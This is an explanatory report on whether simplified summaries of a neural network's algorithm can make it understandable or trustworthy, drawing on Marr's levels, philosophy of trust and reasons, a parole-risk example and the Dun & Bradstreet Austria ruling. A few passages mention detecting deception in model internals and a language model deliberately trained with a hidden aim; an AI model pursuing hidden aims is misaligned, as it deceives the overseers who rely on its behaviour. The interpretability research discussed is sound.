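# Can a simplified summary of a neural network's algorithm make it understandable or trustworthy?

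## What a summary of a network's algorithm is, and what it is meant to achieve

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, try to find the parts and steps inside a trained neural network that produce its behaviour. They often publish a few sentences, a diagram or a formula describing the network's algorithm, which is the sequence of steps from its input to its output. In this report, a *summary* is a description of the algorithm that leaves out detail and is short enough for a person to grasp.

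Many people hope that a summary will make a network understandable and show whether it deserves trust. Sceptics argue that even an accurate summary does neither. Whether they are right depends largely on what "accurate", "understand" and "trust" mean, and on what a network is.

### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network is a long calculation carried out by many simple units, which stand in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. For a unit with two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and a constant b, the activation is

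a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the output, which might be a price, a label for a picture or the next word of a text. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed after training. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

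In a tiny network, anyone can tell from the weights what the network does. For example, a single unit with both weights set to 1 and bias b set to 0 adds two prices. This soon becomes impossible as networks grow. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They could inspect every weight and compute any activation, but neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Language models have billions of weights, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe computer scientists as having built systems that they do not understand.

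Size is only part of what makes a deep network hard to understand. A long list of rules also exceeds anyone's working memory, but a patient reader can check it line by line. Every operation in a deep network can be inspected too, but Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that a reader still can't check the network this way, because its inputs interact in too many ways for anyone to disentangle their effects.

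### Three levels of description

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. The *computational* level describes what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The *algorithmic* level describes the steps the system takes and how it represents information while taking them. The *implementation* level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's own examples was a cash register, which is also the example used here.

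Suppose a customer buys two items, at 2.75 and 1.50. At the computational level, the till adds the prices because the sum is what the customer owes. At the algorithmic level, it adds the digits column by column from the right. First, 5 and 0 make 5. Then 7 and 5 make 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1. Finally, 2, 1 and the carried 1 make 4, giving a total of 4.25. At the implementation level, gear wheels or circuits carry out these steps. A child could follow the same steps with a pencil, and a different till could reach 4.25 by starting at 275 and counting up by one 150 times. The levels are therefore only loosely related, and knowing one is not enough to work out the others.

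*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the scheme to a language model that completes sentences grammatically:

| Level | Shop till | Language model choosing a verb |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Adds the prices | Completes sentences correctly |
| Algorithmic | Adds columns from the right and carries | Finds the subject, identifies its number, picks the matching form of the verb |
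| Implementation | Wheels or circuits | A set of units that encode the subject's number |

A summary, in the sense used here, belongs in the middle row. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) puts the arithmetic on the weights, and the chips that perform it, at the bottom level, where formal knowledge is already close to complete. Researchers lack such knowledge of the levels above.

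Developers choose a network's training objective, which for a language model begins with predicting the next piece of text. Knowing this objective is enough to make some surprising predictions. For example, a system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This difference could be predicted without knowing the model's counting algorithm. A summary of the algorithm therefore has to offer something beyond what we can already learn from the training objective.

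Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct summary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network contains a single idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can match more or less well. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one natural division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real mechanism. Similarly, a cashier treats the till's "carry 1" as a single step, while a repairer treats it as a train of gears. If Williams and colleagues are right, what a summary can safely leave out depends on its purpose.

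### Faithfulness and understanding

A summary is *faithful* if it matches what the network computes on a stated set of inputs, according to a stated measure.

Someone who believes that the till counts upwards one penny at a time will predict every total correctly but be wrong about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness, and a match in the steps as well explanatory faithfulness. In their definition, an explanation implies intermediate values at each layer of the network, and it is faithful to the extent that those values are close to the real activations, for inputs drawn from a particular dataset. For the till, the equivalent test would be to open the case and check whether a wheel passes on a 1 after the second column.

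Whether a summary is faithful can depend on the inputs. If the till has room for only four digits, a basket of 60.00 and 45.00 shows 05.00. The summary "it adds the prices" is then faithful only for baskets under 100, and a week of testing on ordinary shopping might never reveal the error. Researchers call an input *out of distribution* when it differs in kind from those used to train a model or test a summary.

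*Understanding* here means being able to predict what the system will do, answer "what if" questions about it, and explain why it did what it did. A person who understands the till can give the total for a new basket, work out that 2.75 and 1.50 would come to 3.25 if the carrying wheel jammed, and explain the puzzling 05.00. A short description does not guarantee these abilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding closely to compression, because a good explanation covers many observations in few words, but they add that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original without being any easier to understand.

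### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To *rely* on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. A customer who pays 4.25 because the till shows 4.25 relies on the till. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. Here, *trust* means relying on another party and also believing that it is competent and committed to doing what one has entrusted to it. *Trustworthy* means deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it.

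The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when they are let down. Someone who merely relied on something, such as a till that breaks, feels disappointed, while someone who trusted may feel betrayed. We can also rely on people without trusting them. *The Metaphysics of Trust* cites Baier's example of the citizens of Königsberg, who allegedly set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's daily walk. If Kant had skipped his walk one day, they would have had the wrong time but no grievance against him.

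Faithfulness, understanding, reliance, trust and trustworthiness are different things, as the example of a small shop shows. The till's manual contains a faithful summary of how the till works, but the new assistant cannot read the notation, so the summary does not help her understand the till. Her older colleague has never opened the manual, but from long experience she can predict the till's errors, say what would trigger them and explain them to customers. Because she understands the till, she does not rely on it for large baskets and adds those up on paper. The customers rely on the till without understanding it, and it would be odd to say that they trust it. They trust the shopkeeper, who does not deserve it because he sometimes rings up an item twice. An honest shopkeeper who has just opened across the road is trustworthy, but nobody trusts her yet because she has had no customers.

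People sometimes deliberately trust someone more than the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes parents who half expect their teenagers to abuse the favour of borrowing the family car but lend it anyway, hoping that being trusted will make them more responsible. It treats this case as unusual, but the case shows why we shouldn't infer that someone is trustworthy from the fact that somebody trusts them.

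### The argument against summaries

The sceptical argument has two strands, which rest on different premises. One is the argument from omission:

1. A person can grasp only a short description.
2. A network that does a complicated task well depends on more detail than a short description can hold.
3. Some of the detail that the summary leaves out changes what the network does, in cases that matter.
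4. So a person who has only the summary will fail to understand the network in those cases.

The other is the argument from reasons:

5. Trust between people rests on why the other person acts: on what they believe, what they want and what they take to count in favour of acting.
6. A summary of an algorithm, even one that omits nothing important, describes how a system computes, and not why it acts in this sense.
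7. So the summary does not supply what trust between people rests on.

Either argument could be wrong even if the other is right. The argument from reasons would still apply to a network small enough to describe completely, even though the argument from omission would not.

The argument from omission depends mostly on premise 3. Every summary leaves things out. Omitting the metal of the wheels from an account of the till makes no prediction wrong, but omitting the four-digit limit makes the prediction for a large basket wrong by exactly 100. An omission matters if the missing detail affects the use someone makes of the summary, and we can only find that out case by case.

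Premise 2 can also be challenged. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that if a network performs well on examples outside its training data, it must have learned regularities, which make shorter descriptions possible. From this they propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn. They present it as a conjecture on which all of mechanistic interpretability depends. They also concede that a network may have memorised some of its answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, in which case there is less of an algorithm to find.

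The argument from reasons relies on the view that trust depends partly on motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that supports this view, in which an employer dependably treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. The women can predict his conduct perfectly, but they would call him untrustworthy if they knew his motive. Other philosophers don't make motive part of trust. On what the encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, so a summary that improves prediction is enough for trust. Critics reply that these views fail to distinguish trust from reliance, which seems right in the employer's case. But the views that require good motives also require competence, and a description of how a system works is relevant to judging its competence.

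Some philosophers also dispute premise 6. They are willing to explain a machine's output by beliefs and desires, much as we explain what a person does, so they see a narrower gap between "how" and "why" than the premise implies.

Both strands assume that explanation comes first and trust follows. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, defends a version of this assumption, that transparency is necessary for trust. Since the available methods make networks clearer only to some observers, he recommends looking for trustworthiness in the whole system of people and technology around an AI. Patients and airline passengers already trust experts whose work they don't fully understand, and *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions whether explanation has to come first. It suggests that people may need trust precisely because explanation is hard.

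### What a summary could do

A summary of a network's algorithm can at most give people evidence about whether the network deserves their trust, or show them what to repair so that it does; the summary does not itself make the network trustworthy. The case for mechanistic interpretability, fairly stated, rests on the more modest claims about evidence and repair.

The first aim is prediction. A system's good record is a reason to rely on it in similar conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network known only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle, whose statements we can believe only for outside reasons, such as past success. But someone who knows that the till has four digits can predict that it will fail at 105.00 without having seen it fail.

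A summary is also meant to help people repair a network. Williams and colleagues stress that a mechanistic explanation supports intervention because it identifies the parts responsible for a behaviour, which indicates what to change. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) describes breaking a network into components, identifying their roles and combining these into an account of the whole. Rabiza expects this to uncover elements that older ways of explaining AI systems may overlook.

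The most ambitious hope is to detect bad aims. Suppose someone rigs a till to add a penny to every fortieth basket. An inspector who tests ten baskets may well find nothing, but one who opens the case can find the extra wheel that adds the penny. Williams and colleagues list detecting deception from a model's internals among the field's open problems, along with the prior question of whether current models have the states of mind that lying requires. In the till's case, the deceiver is the person who rigged it, but a trained network may have no such person behind it, since nobody designed its mechanism.

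Each of these uses requires the summary to be accurate wherever someone relies on it, so the inspector's summary is worthless if it leaves out the extra wheel. The summary doesn't have to be complete or give reasons for action. Someone could accept the argument from reasons entirely and still want the rigged till opened.

So there are three questions to put to any particular summary:

1. *Is it true where it matters?* This asks on which inputs and by which measure somebody has shown it to be faithful, and whether those include the cases in which an error would do harm.
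2. *Is it the right kind of explanation?* A repairer may need steps and parts, while a customer who wants to know why she paid for the same item twice may need an account of the shopkeeper's motives.
3. *Do people judge the system better when they have it?* Feeling better informed does not count. The test is whether people with the summary predict the system more accurately than people without it, follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

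## A judge's sentence: explaining a decision by reasons rather than by brain activity

In an example from Zerilli, a judge is asked why she passed a lenient sentence, and she says she believed that the offender was remorseful and genuinely wanted to rehabilitate. The example is meant to be ordinary, since judges, councils and companies explain much of what they decide this way. Philosophers call her answer a *reason explanation*, which explains an action by what the agent believed, wanted and took to count in favour of acting.

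The judge's answer is also very short. It omits nearly everything that happened in her head between the last speech and the sentence, yet courts accept such answers every day. If an explanation had to include most of the process behind a decision, no human decision would ever have been explained. So shortness alone doesn't disqualify a summary of a network's algorithm as an explanation, though the summary may have other faults.

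### What a listener can do with a reason

Suppose the offender is a burglar, and the judge gives him eighteen months where three years is usual.

A lawyer who hears her reason can predict that a burglar with the same record who laughs at his victim in court will probably get a longer sentence. The prosecutor can dispute the remorse by showing that the burglar boasted about the job to a friend that morning. Or he can grant that the remorse was real and argue that it shouldn't halve the sentence of a man on his fourth conviction. An appeal court can ask whether the law allows remorse to count at all. If the judge had said that she was lenient because the burglar went to her old school, the court would probably overturn the sentence for that reason alone. Anyone who keeps a record of her decisions can also check whether she applies her reason consistently, and can ask her to explain herself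 if remorseful men keep getting eighteen months and remorseful women three years.

Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren observe in *Lost in Translation* that giving reasons serves due process for the person subject to the decision and acknowledges that person's agency. The burglar could, in principle, answer the judge's reasons.

Now suppose a neuroscientist explains the sentence instead, correctly reporting that activity rose in one part of the judge's frontal cortex and fell in another, and that her motor system then produced the words "eighteen months". This explanation is about as short as the judge's, but the prosecutor can't contest it because it contains nothing about the burglar. The appeal court can't use it to tell whether the law permits the sentence, since no statute mentions the frontal cortex. To predict the next sentence from it, the lawyer would need to know how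 the next burglar's behaviour will affect the judge's brain.

Zerilli makes a similar point about a council that bans tall buildings. The council could explain the ban by giving the two or three considerations that influenced the majority, such as the belief that it would protect local recreational facilities. This would be much easier and more useful than scanning members' brains at crucial moments before the vote.

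The judge may be wrong about her own reasons. Experiments show that people misreport their reasons, and some people lie. Checking her stated reasons against her past sentences offers some protection, but only over many cases.

### Dennett's chess computer

Much of the debate about whether machines can have reasons draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a thing will do. His favourite example was a chess-playing computer.

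We take the *physical stance* when we predict a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. For the computer, we would follow the flow of electrons after someone presses a key. This works in principle for everything but is hardly ever practical. We take the *design stance* when we ignore the material and predict from how the parts are meant to work, as a mechanic does with a diagram of a chainsaw. For the computer, we would work through what may be millions of lines of code that it will run after our move.

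To take the *intentional stance* is to treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what it ought to do given them. With a chess computer, we assume that it wants to win and that it knows the rules and the position of the pieces. It may have twenty or thirty legal moves, but a decent player can rank them and predict that it will probably make one of the best four, without having seen any of its code. We can also use the stance to explain a move afterwards. We might say that the computer moved its knight because that was the best move available, and anyone who knows chess can judge whether it was.

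A summary of a network's algorithm belongs to the design stance, since it describes parts and steps. Dennett's example suggests that a description one level up, at the intentional stance, may take less work and be more useful. But the intentional stance only predicts what a rational player would do. If a bug made the computer give away its queen whenever its clock read noon, nobody would foresee that by treating the computer as a rational player, and whoever repaired it would have to go back to the code. People who wonder whether to trust a system are often thinking of such malfunctions, and Zerilli accepts that these call for a design-level explanation.

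Dennett saw no need to settle whether the computer *really* has beliefs. By his definition, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find this too close to saying that agency depends on the observer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Such evidence can mislead, so on List's version, unlike Dennett's, a system could be easy to predict as if it had beliefs and still have none.

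### Can a reason be a cause?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that when people have more than one reason to do something, the reason they act on is the one that causes them to act. Suppose the judge believed that the burglar was remorseful and also knew that the local prison was full. Either thought would make leniency sensible. But if only the first caused her to be lenient, "because the prison was full" is a false explanation of her sentence, even though she had that thought too. On Davidson's view, the judge's explanation is partly a claim about causes, so it could conflict with the neuroscientist's.

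Davidson later added that a belief is an event in the brain under another description, and that no strict laws connect the two descriptions. On this view, the judge and the neuroscientist may be describing the same cause, but only the judge mentions what she saw as reasons for leniency.

If Davidson is right, a reason explanation is a claim about what happened inside the agent, so it can be false even if it fits every decision she has ever made.

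According to List, a mental state is a "difference-making cause" of an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. The judge's belief meets both conditions. She would have given the burglar three years if she had not held it. If she had held it but slept worse, and her neurons had fired in a slightly different pattern, she would still have given him eighteen months.

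The exact pattern of firing in the judge's brain fails this test. Without it, a very similar one would probably have occurred, and she would still have believed the burglar was remorseful and given the same sentence. List concludes that specific brain states are too fine-grained to explain what people do. List leaves the question open for AI systems, where we have to ask of each system whether its low-level or higher-level states better explain its actions.

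A summary, however, can describe a system at a higher level than the firing of each neuron. Suppose the neuroscientist found a pattern that was present whenever the judge took someone to be remorseful and absent whenever she didn't, and that suppressing it made her sentences harsher. That pattern would pass List's test as well as the belief does, and it is hard to say how finding the pattern would then differ from finding the belief. The argument from reasons rests on the assumption that a summary of an algorithm describes only how a system computes, never why it acts. That assumption seems right for the statement about the frontal cortex, but it may be wrong for a higher-level summary.

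### Cappelen and Dever's argument

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) is more critical of looking inside a network for an explanation. It imagines Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her everything. The network has ten layers of 128 units, with about 150,000 connections between them, and its input is a list of some 100,000 numbers about her. Lucie watches the calculation run, points to one number in the middle of it, 13,483, and asks what it means for her creditworthiness, but the bank replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself.

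Their argument about explanation comes at the end of the book. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. People have long explained and justified their own actions and those of others.
2. They have done so without any knowledge of the internal structure of the neural networks in their heads.
3. So knowledge of internal computational structure is unnecessary for explanation.
4. It is tempting to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant to explanation.
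5. If it is irrelevant, then studying a network's internal structure is the wrong way to make AI explainable.

Cappelen and Dever call the fact about humans indisputable. They are more careful about step 4, which they call only "exceedingly tempting", but they seem less cautious in the book's last sentence, where they write that this kind of approach "will never lead to the space of reasons".

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Most people can pick a ripe melon without chemical analysis, but chemistry is still relevant to ripeness. Courts are a better example. List points out that judges distinguish a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and a competent adult from someone acting under compulsion. Whether a man was asleep is a fact about the state of his brain and body. In ordinary cases nobody asks about it, because everyone assumes his brain and body were working normally,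 but the court consults a doctor when there is doubt.

According to step 3, explanation can do without knowledge of internal structure. This may not hold beyond people, because all the evidence for it comes from people explaining people. The lawyer who hears that remorse moved the judge already knows a great deal that she didn't say. He knows what remorse looks like, roughly how much it tends to soften people, and that it won't lead her to free a man who has just threatened a witness. He knows this because he has a similar brain and upbringing, and learned the word "remorse" in similar situations. He has no theory of the judge's brain, but having a similar brain himself gives him some of the knowledge such a theory would provide.

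Networks lack this common ground, as Cappelen and Dever themselves explain. Their artificial neurons differ from ours physically and in how they process inputs. Networks have no emotions or sensory experience like ours, and no childhood in which to learn a language. Cappelen and Dever conclude that theories of meaning built around people need adjusting before they fit machines. These differences also make it risky to assume that the kind of explanation we accept for a judge's decision will be enough for a network's.

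People can also punish one another. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects a Black woman called April because of her race and gender. Others can blame Herbert or take him to court, which gives him a motive to decide carefully. If a fully automated system ranks April last on the same grounds, there may be nobody to blame, and the system has no reputation or salary to lose. A judge gives her reasons to people who can embarrass her, overrule her or end her career. People have rarely had to rely on reason-giving without that pressure, so we don't know how well it would work.

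Cappelen and Dever's own discussion of a stop-sign detector gives another reason to look inside a network. The detector is a network trained on photographs with and without stop signs. Its training shows that it responds to some property that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked, but that property may not be *being a stop sign*. A few bits of coloured tape on the sign, or altered pixels that people can't see, may be enough to make the detector fail. Two networks trained on the same photographs may respond to different properties. Cappelen and Dever use this to argue against treating the network's output as mere evidence, without any meaning. But if good results on familiar photographs can't reveal which property a network responds to, its internal structure is an obvious place to look. The problem seldom arises between people, because someone with normal eyesight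 still recognises a stop sign with tape on it.

They are still right that the meaning of a system's states depends on things outside it, such as how people trained it and what they use it for. The second wheel of the shop till, for example, stands for tens of pence only because a shop uses the till to add prices, and nobody could learn this by examining the wheel alone. Similarly, a researcher who finds a pattern inside a network also has to study the network's training and use before saying what the pattern is about.

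### Zerilli's parole network

Zerilli makes a more modest claim than Cappelen and Dever. He argues that people can *often* judge whether an automated decision is justified from an explanation that has the structure of a reason explanation, or something close to it, as long as it also tracks the system's behaviour. An explanation tracks the behaviour if it lets people predict it well above chance, including for inputs new to the system.

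Tracking matters because we can judge a decision only if the factors cited actually influenced it. Zerilli tests for this by asking whether we could have predicted the outcome from those factors. He requires only that the explanation do no worse than the ones human officials give.

His main example is a network that classes prisoners as high or low risk when they come up for parole. It takes in 80 facts about each prisoner and passes them through three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. Zerilli doesn't claim that it literally believes anything. He proposes to treat the generalisations it has learned as playing the part of beliefs, and the task of assigning a risk score as playing the part of a desire. Put very crudely, the "beliefs" might be:

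- If the offence is more serious than level 8 and the prisoner is over 21, the risk is high.
- If the prisoner's count of past episodes is above a certain number, the risk is high.
- If the prisoner has behaved well, the risk is low.

Anyone can predict from these rules alone that a well-behaved first offender of 18, convicted of an offence at level 7, will be rated low risk. Zerilli admits that the example is simplistic but says it isn't fanciful. Several American states have used a risk tool with 137 variables, and researchers could predict its scores from just the offender's age and number of previous convictions. As far as anyone knows, that tool was not a neural network. If one of the rules linked Hispanic heritage with high risk, a prisoner could challenge the legality of his score without seeing any of the weights.

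The judge's reason gave her listeners something close to this. With such an explanation, someone who already knows the standards of fair sentencing can assess the decision, though Zerilli does not say that the explanation shows the decision to be right.

Davidson's point is a problem for one of Zerilli's own examples. Suppose a tool uses criminal history and age, which are both correlated with race in the data, but doesn't use race. An explanation that cites race might still predict the scores well. Zerilli concedes that it would be "in some measure misleading" but thinks it valuable because it picks up a real correlation. By Davidson's standard it is false, because race did not cause the score. A prisoner who argues on appeal, relying on this explanation, that the tool took his race as an input will lose that point as soon as the developer produces the list of inputs, even if he could have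 won a different appeal about unequal effects.

Zerilli also wavers over which features make an explanation useful. At one point he says that brevity and predictive accuracy are what count, so an explanation that never mentions beliefs or desires might serve equally well. But the neuroscientist's statement about the frontal cortex was brief, and even if it had predicted every sentence the judge ever passed, the prosecutor would still have had nothing to contest. He needs an explanation that refers to the factors in sentencing rules, such as remorse, age and previous convictions. A plain list of the inputs that raised a score could meet that need, whether or not anyone calls them beliefs.

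Zerilli's argument also assumes good faith. A human parole officer may have an undisclosed connection with a prisoner, and his decisions will then stay puzzling until someone exposes it. Zerilli holds that the machine-learning systems he discusses are not sophisticated enough to have ulterior motives. The assumption seems reasonable for the systems in his 2020 paper, which sort cases into classes. But researchers have since deliberately trained a language model to have a hidden aim, so the assumption no longer holds for networks in general.

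Zerilli himself says we need a deeper explanation when the reason-like one fails to predict what the system does, or when the system is so simple that it barely makes a "decision" at all. In the second case, a full account is easy to give. People also need a deeper explanation when they want to repair or improve a system.

Sometimes we know a system's reason but not how to interpret it. Zerilli's example is a system that finds an association between asthma and recovery from pneumonia. The association probably exists because doctors treat pneumonia more aggressively in patients with asthma, which improves their odds, rather than because asthma protects them. A hospital that assumed asthma lowered the risk might send home the patients who most need care. A summary of the network's algorithm would describe the association accurately but leave out this explanation, because it concerns what doctors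 do.

### Does a network have reasons at all?

Baum and colleagues also want AI systems to give reasons, and they specify more precisely what kind. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, while a *motivating* reason is whatever the agent relied on, true or not. In their example, a person eats spinach because they believe it is a good source of iron. The belief is false, so it gives them no normative reason to eat spinach, but it is still their motivating reason.

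They then loosen the second idea to fit software. On their "functional" view, a piece of information is a system's motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of it.

Herbert's case shows why they think this is useful. He now has a program to advise him, and it excludes April, whom he wants to keep on the shortlist. Without an explanation, he can only guess whether he or the program is right. If he learns that the program marked her down for having less work experience than the others, he can check. He may have misread her application, or he may have the facts right but think her experience should count differently for this job. Either way, he can decide on the merits, and Baum and colleagues argue that only then is he in a position to take responsibility for the decision.

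They acknowledge that such explanations may be hard to produce. A network may contain no process that resembles reasoning. If it does contain one, the process may be spread over so many units that nobody can find it, or be too alien for people to follow. They reply that our explanations of one another are also rough approximations of something far more complex. Researchers can approximate a network too, for instance by building a simpler model that behaves much the same way in similar cases.

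Graff (2025) replies to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. He argues that the methods now used to explain opaque models fit neither of the two main families of philosophical theories about reason explanations.

One family of theories treats reasons as causes or dispositions. Neural networks contain many causes, but Graff objects that it is unclear how these could amount to taking something to count in favour of a decision, which is what makes a cause a motivating reason. A good lunch might have caused the judge's leniency, but it would not have been her reason, because she didn't think it counted in favour of a shorter sentence. Davidson's theory identifies which of the judge's reasons caused her decision, but it doesn't treat every cause of the decision as a reason.

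The other family treats a reason explanation as an interpretation that shows what was good about the decision from the decision-maker's point of view. Anyone who offers one should be able to answer further questions accurately about why the decision-maker thought the decision was right. If we ask the judge why remorse matters to her, she may say that a remorseful man is less likely to offend again, or that he deserves another chance. We can't get that kind of answer about why the parole network counts being over 21 against a prisoner. Its developers can say that older prisoners in the training data reoffended more often, but that explains where the rule came from, not why anyone would think it right. Graff adds that this kind of interpretation assumes a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns, which he denies that black-box models have.

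He recommends describing the outputs of explanation methods as causal explanations. He warns that talking about reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely too much on a system.

Herbert can check April's work experience just as well if we say that her shorter experience *caused* the low ranking. On Baum and colleagues' functional view, a reason needs to be little more than that, so for this purpose the disagreement is partly about the word "reason". But the word can affect what Herbert assumes. If a human colleague said "she has less experience", Herbert could assume that the colleague would reconsider on learning that April had taken two years off to nurse a parent, because he would be relying on the colleague's understanding of why experience matters. The program's explanation gives him no grounds for the same assumption, and if he makes it anyway, he does what Graff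 is worried about. Graff seems right that these explanations don't provide what trust between people depends on, though Baum and colleagues also seem right that Herbert decides better with one than without.

Graff's argument is most convincing for systems that only sort or score. A language model can produce a fluent answer to almost any question about why a decision was right, but Graff asks for accurate answers, and fluency is poor evidence of accuracy.

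### Looking for beliefs inside the network

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a way to connect the inside of a network with reasons. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a proposition, such as "the burglar is remorseful". Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system that records as many of an AI's propositional attitudes as possible over time. To keep the list finite, the log might cover only attitudes active at the moment, such as a judgement the AI is making.

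Chalmers also describes reason logging, which would also record the system's reasons for its attitudes, and mechanism logging, which would record the internal mechanisms responsible for those attitudes, where researchers can find them. He expects reasons to be more helpful to ordinary people and mechanisms to be more helpful to scientists. For human beings, we have only piecemeal methods, based largely on behaviour and occasionally on a known correlation with a brain state. Chalmers calls the programme highly nontrivial, but if researchers succeeded, they would know more about a machine's reasons than anyone has known about a judge's.

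The proposal contradicts Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that a system's internal workings are irrelevant, but it isn't confused. We can describe how the shop till's wheels turn and also say that the till adds prices. List argues that we can likewise describe an AI system both by its algorithm and by its beliefs and goals. Whether the second description is true of a given system is then largely an empirical question, and some of the evidence is internal. List cites 2023 work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units in language models that reliably encode where places are and when things happened.

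A unit that encodes a city's location is far from being a reason for acting. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) tries to narrow this gap by calculating a "reason vector" for individual units. The paper reports that intervening on a unit in line with its vector changes the network's output as expected. This partly satisfies Davidson, who wanted reasons to be causes. It would not satisfy Graff, because a unit can push the output in a certain direction even if nothing takes the push to be justified.

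### A stricter standard for machines?

Zerilli thinks that when a machine takes over a job that people used to do, the same standards should apply to it, unless there is some special reason why not. A judge doesn't have to explain her decision by describing her brain activity, so by that standard nobody should have to explain a network's decision by describing its weights. He also argues that brains and deep networks are alike in the relevant respect, since a complete description of either would be unintelligible, so he sees little sense in demanding a radically different kind of explanation for one than for the other.

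The complaint has some merit. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed that regulators be able to require more transparent AI in certain safety-critical fields, such as law, medicine and finance, even if it is less accurate. No judge or doctor is transparent in that sense. A loan officer may warm to an applicant in the first few seconds because she is well dressed, and later sincerely cite her income as the reason for approving the loan.

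In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters denies that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. A reason is regulative when giving it affects what a person does next. Once the judge has told the court that she gave the burglar a shorter sentence because of remorse, she is under pressure, from others and from herself, to treat the next remorseful burglar the same way. Even if remorse was not quite what moved her the first time, her statement helps make it a real factor in her later decisions. An explanation of the parole network has no such effect on the network, so a wrong explanation does not become more accurate over time.

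This seems the best answer to the charge, and it explains why the lawyer can rely on the judge's stated reason without access to her brain. It has less force where nobody needs to rely on the decision-maker's future conduct, as in scientific research, where people mostly want to know whether a particular result is justified. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that explainable AI *can* supply reasons the public can assess in scientific research, and notes that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in science done entirely by humans.

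The comparison with people is also incomplete because a network is much easier to test. A short program can quickly give a parole network the same burglar's case a thousand times, changing one fact about him each time. Nobody can test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the earlier versions. Requiring such a test before a prison uses the network is stricter than anything we ask of judges, but it is also far easier to meet.

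## A refused phone contract: explaining a decision with a simpler model

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The check was done by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at this rating. Her case eventually reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025.

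The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It had also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with refusing her a phone contract for €10 a month. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was factually wrong.

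That court appointed an expert, who thought the company should hand over much more: the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

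### What the Court asked for

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula alone would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because people can't easily understand either. However complicated the calculation, the company still had to explain it in a way that let CK understand which of her data it had used.

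They also said the Vienna court could find it enough for the company to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

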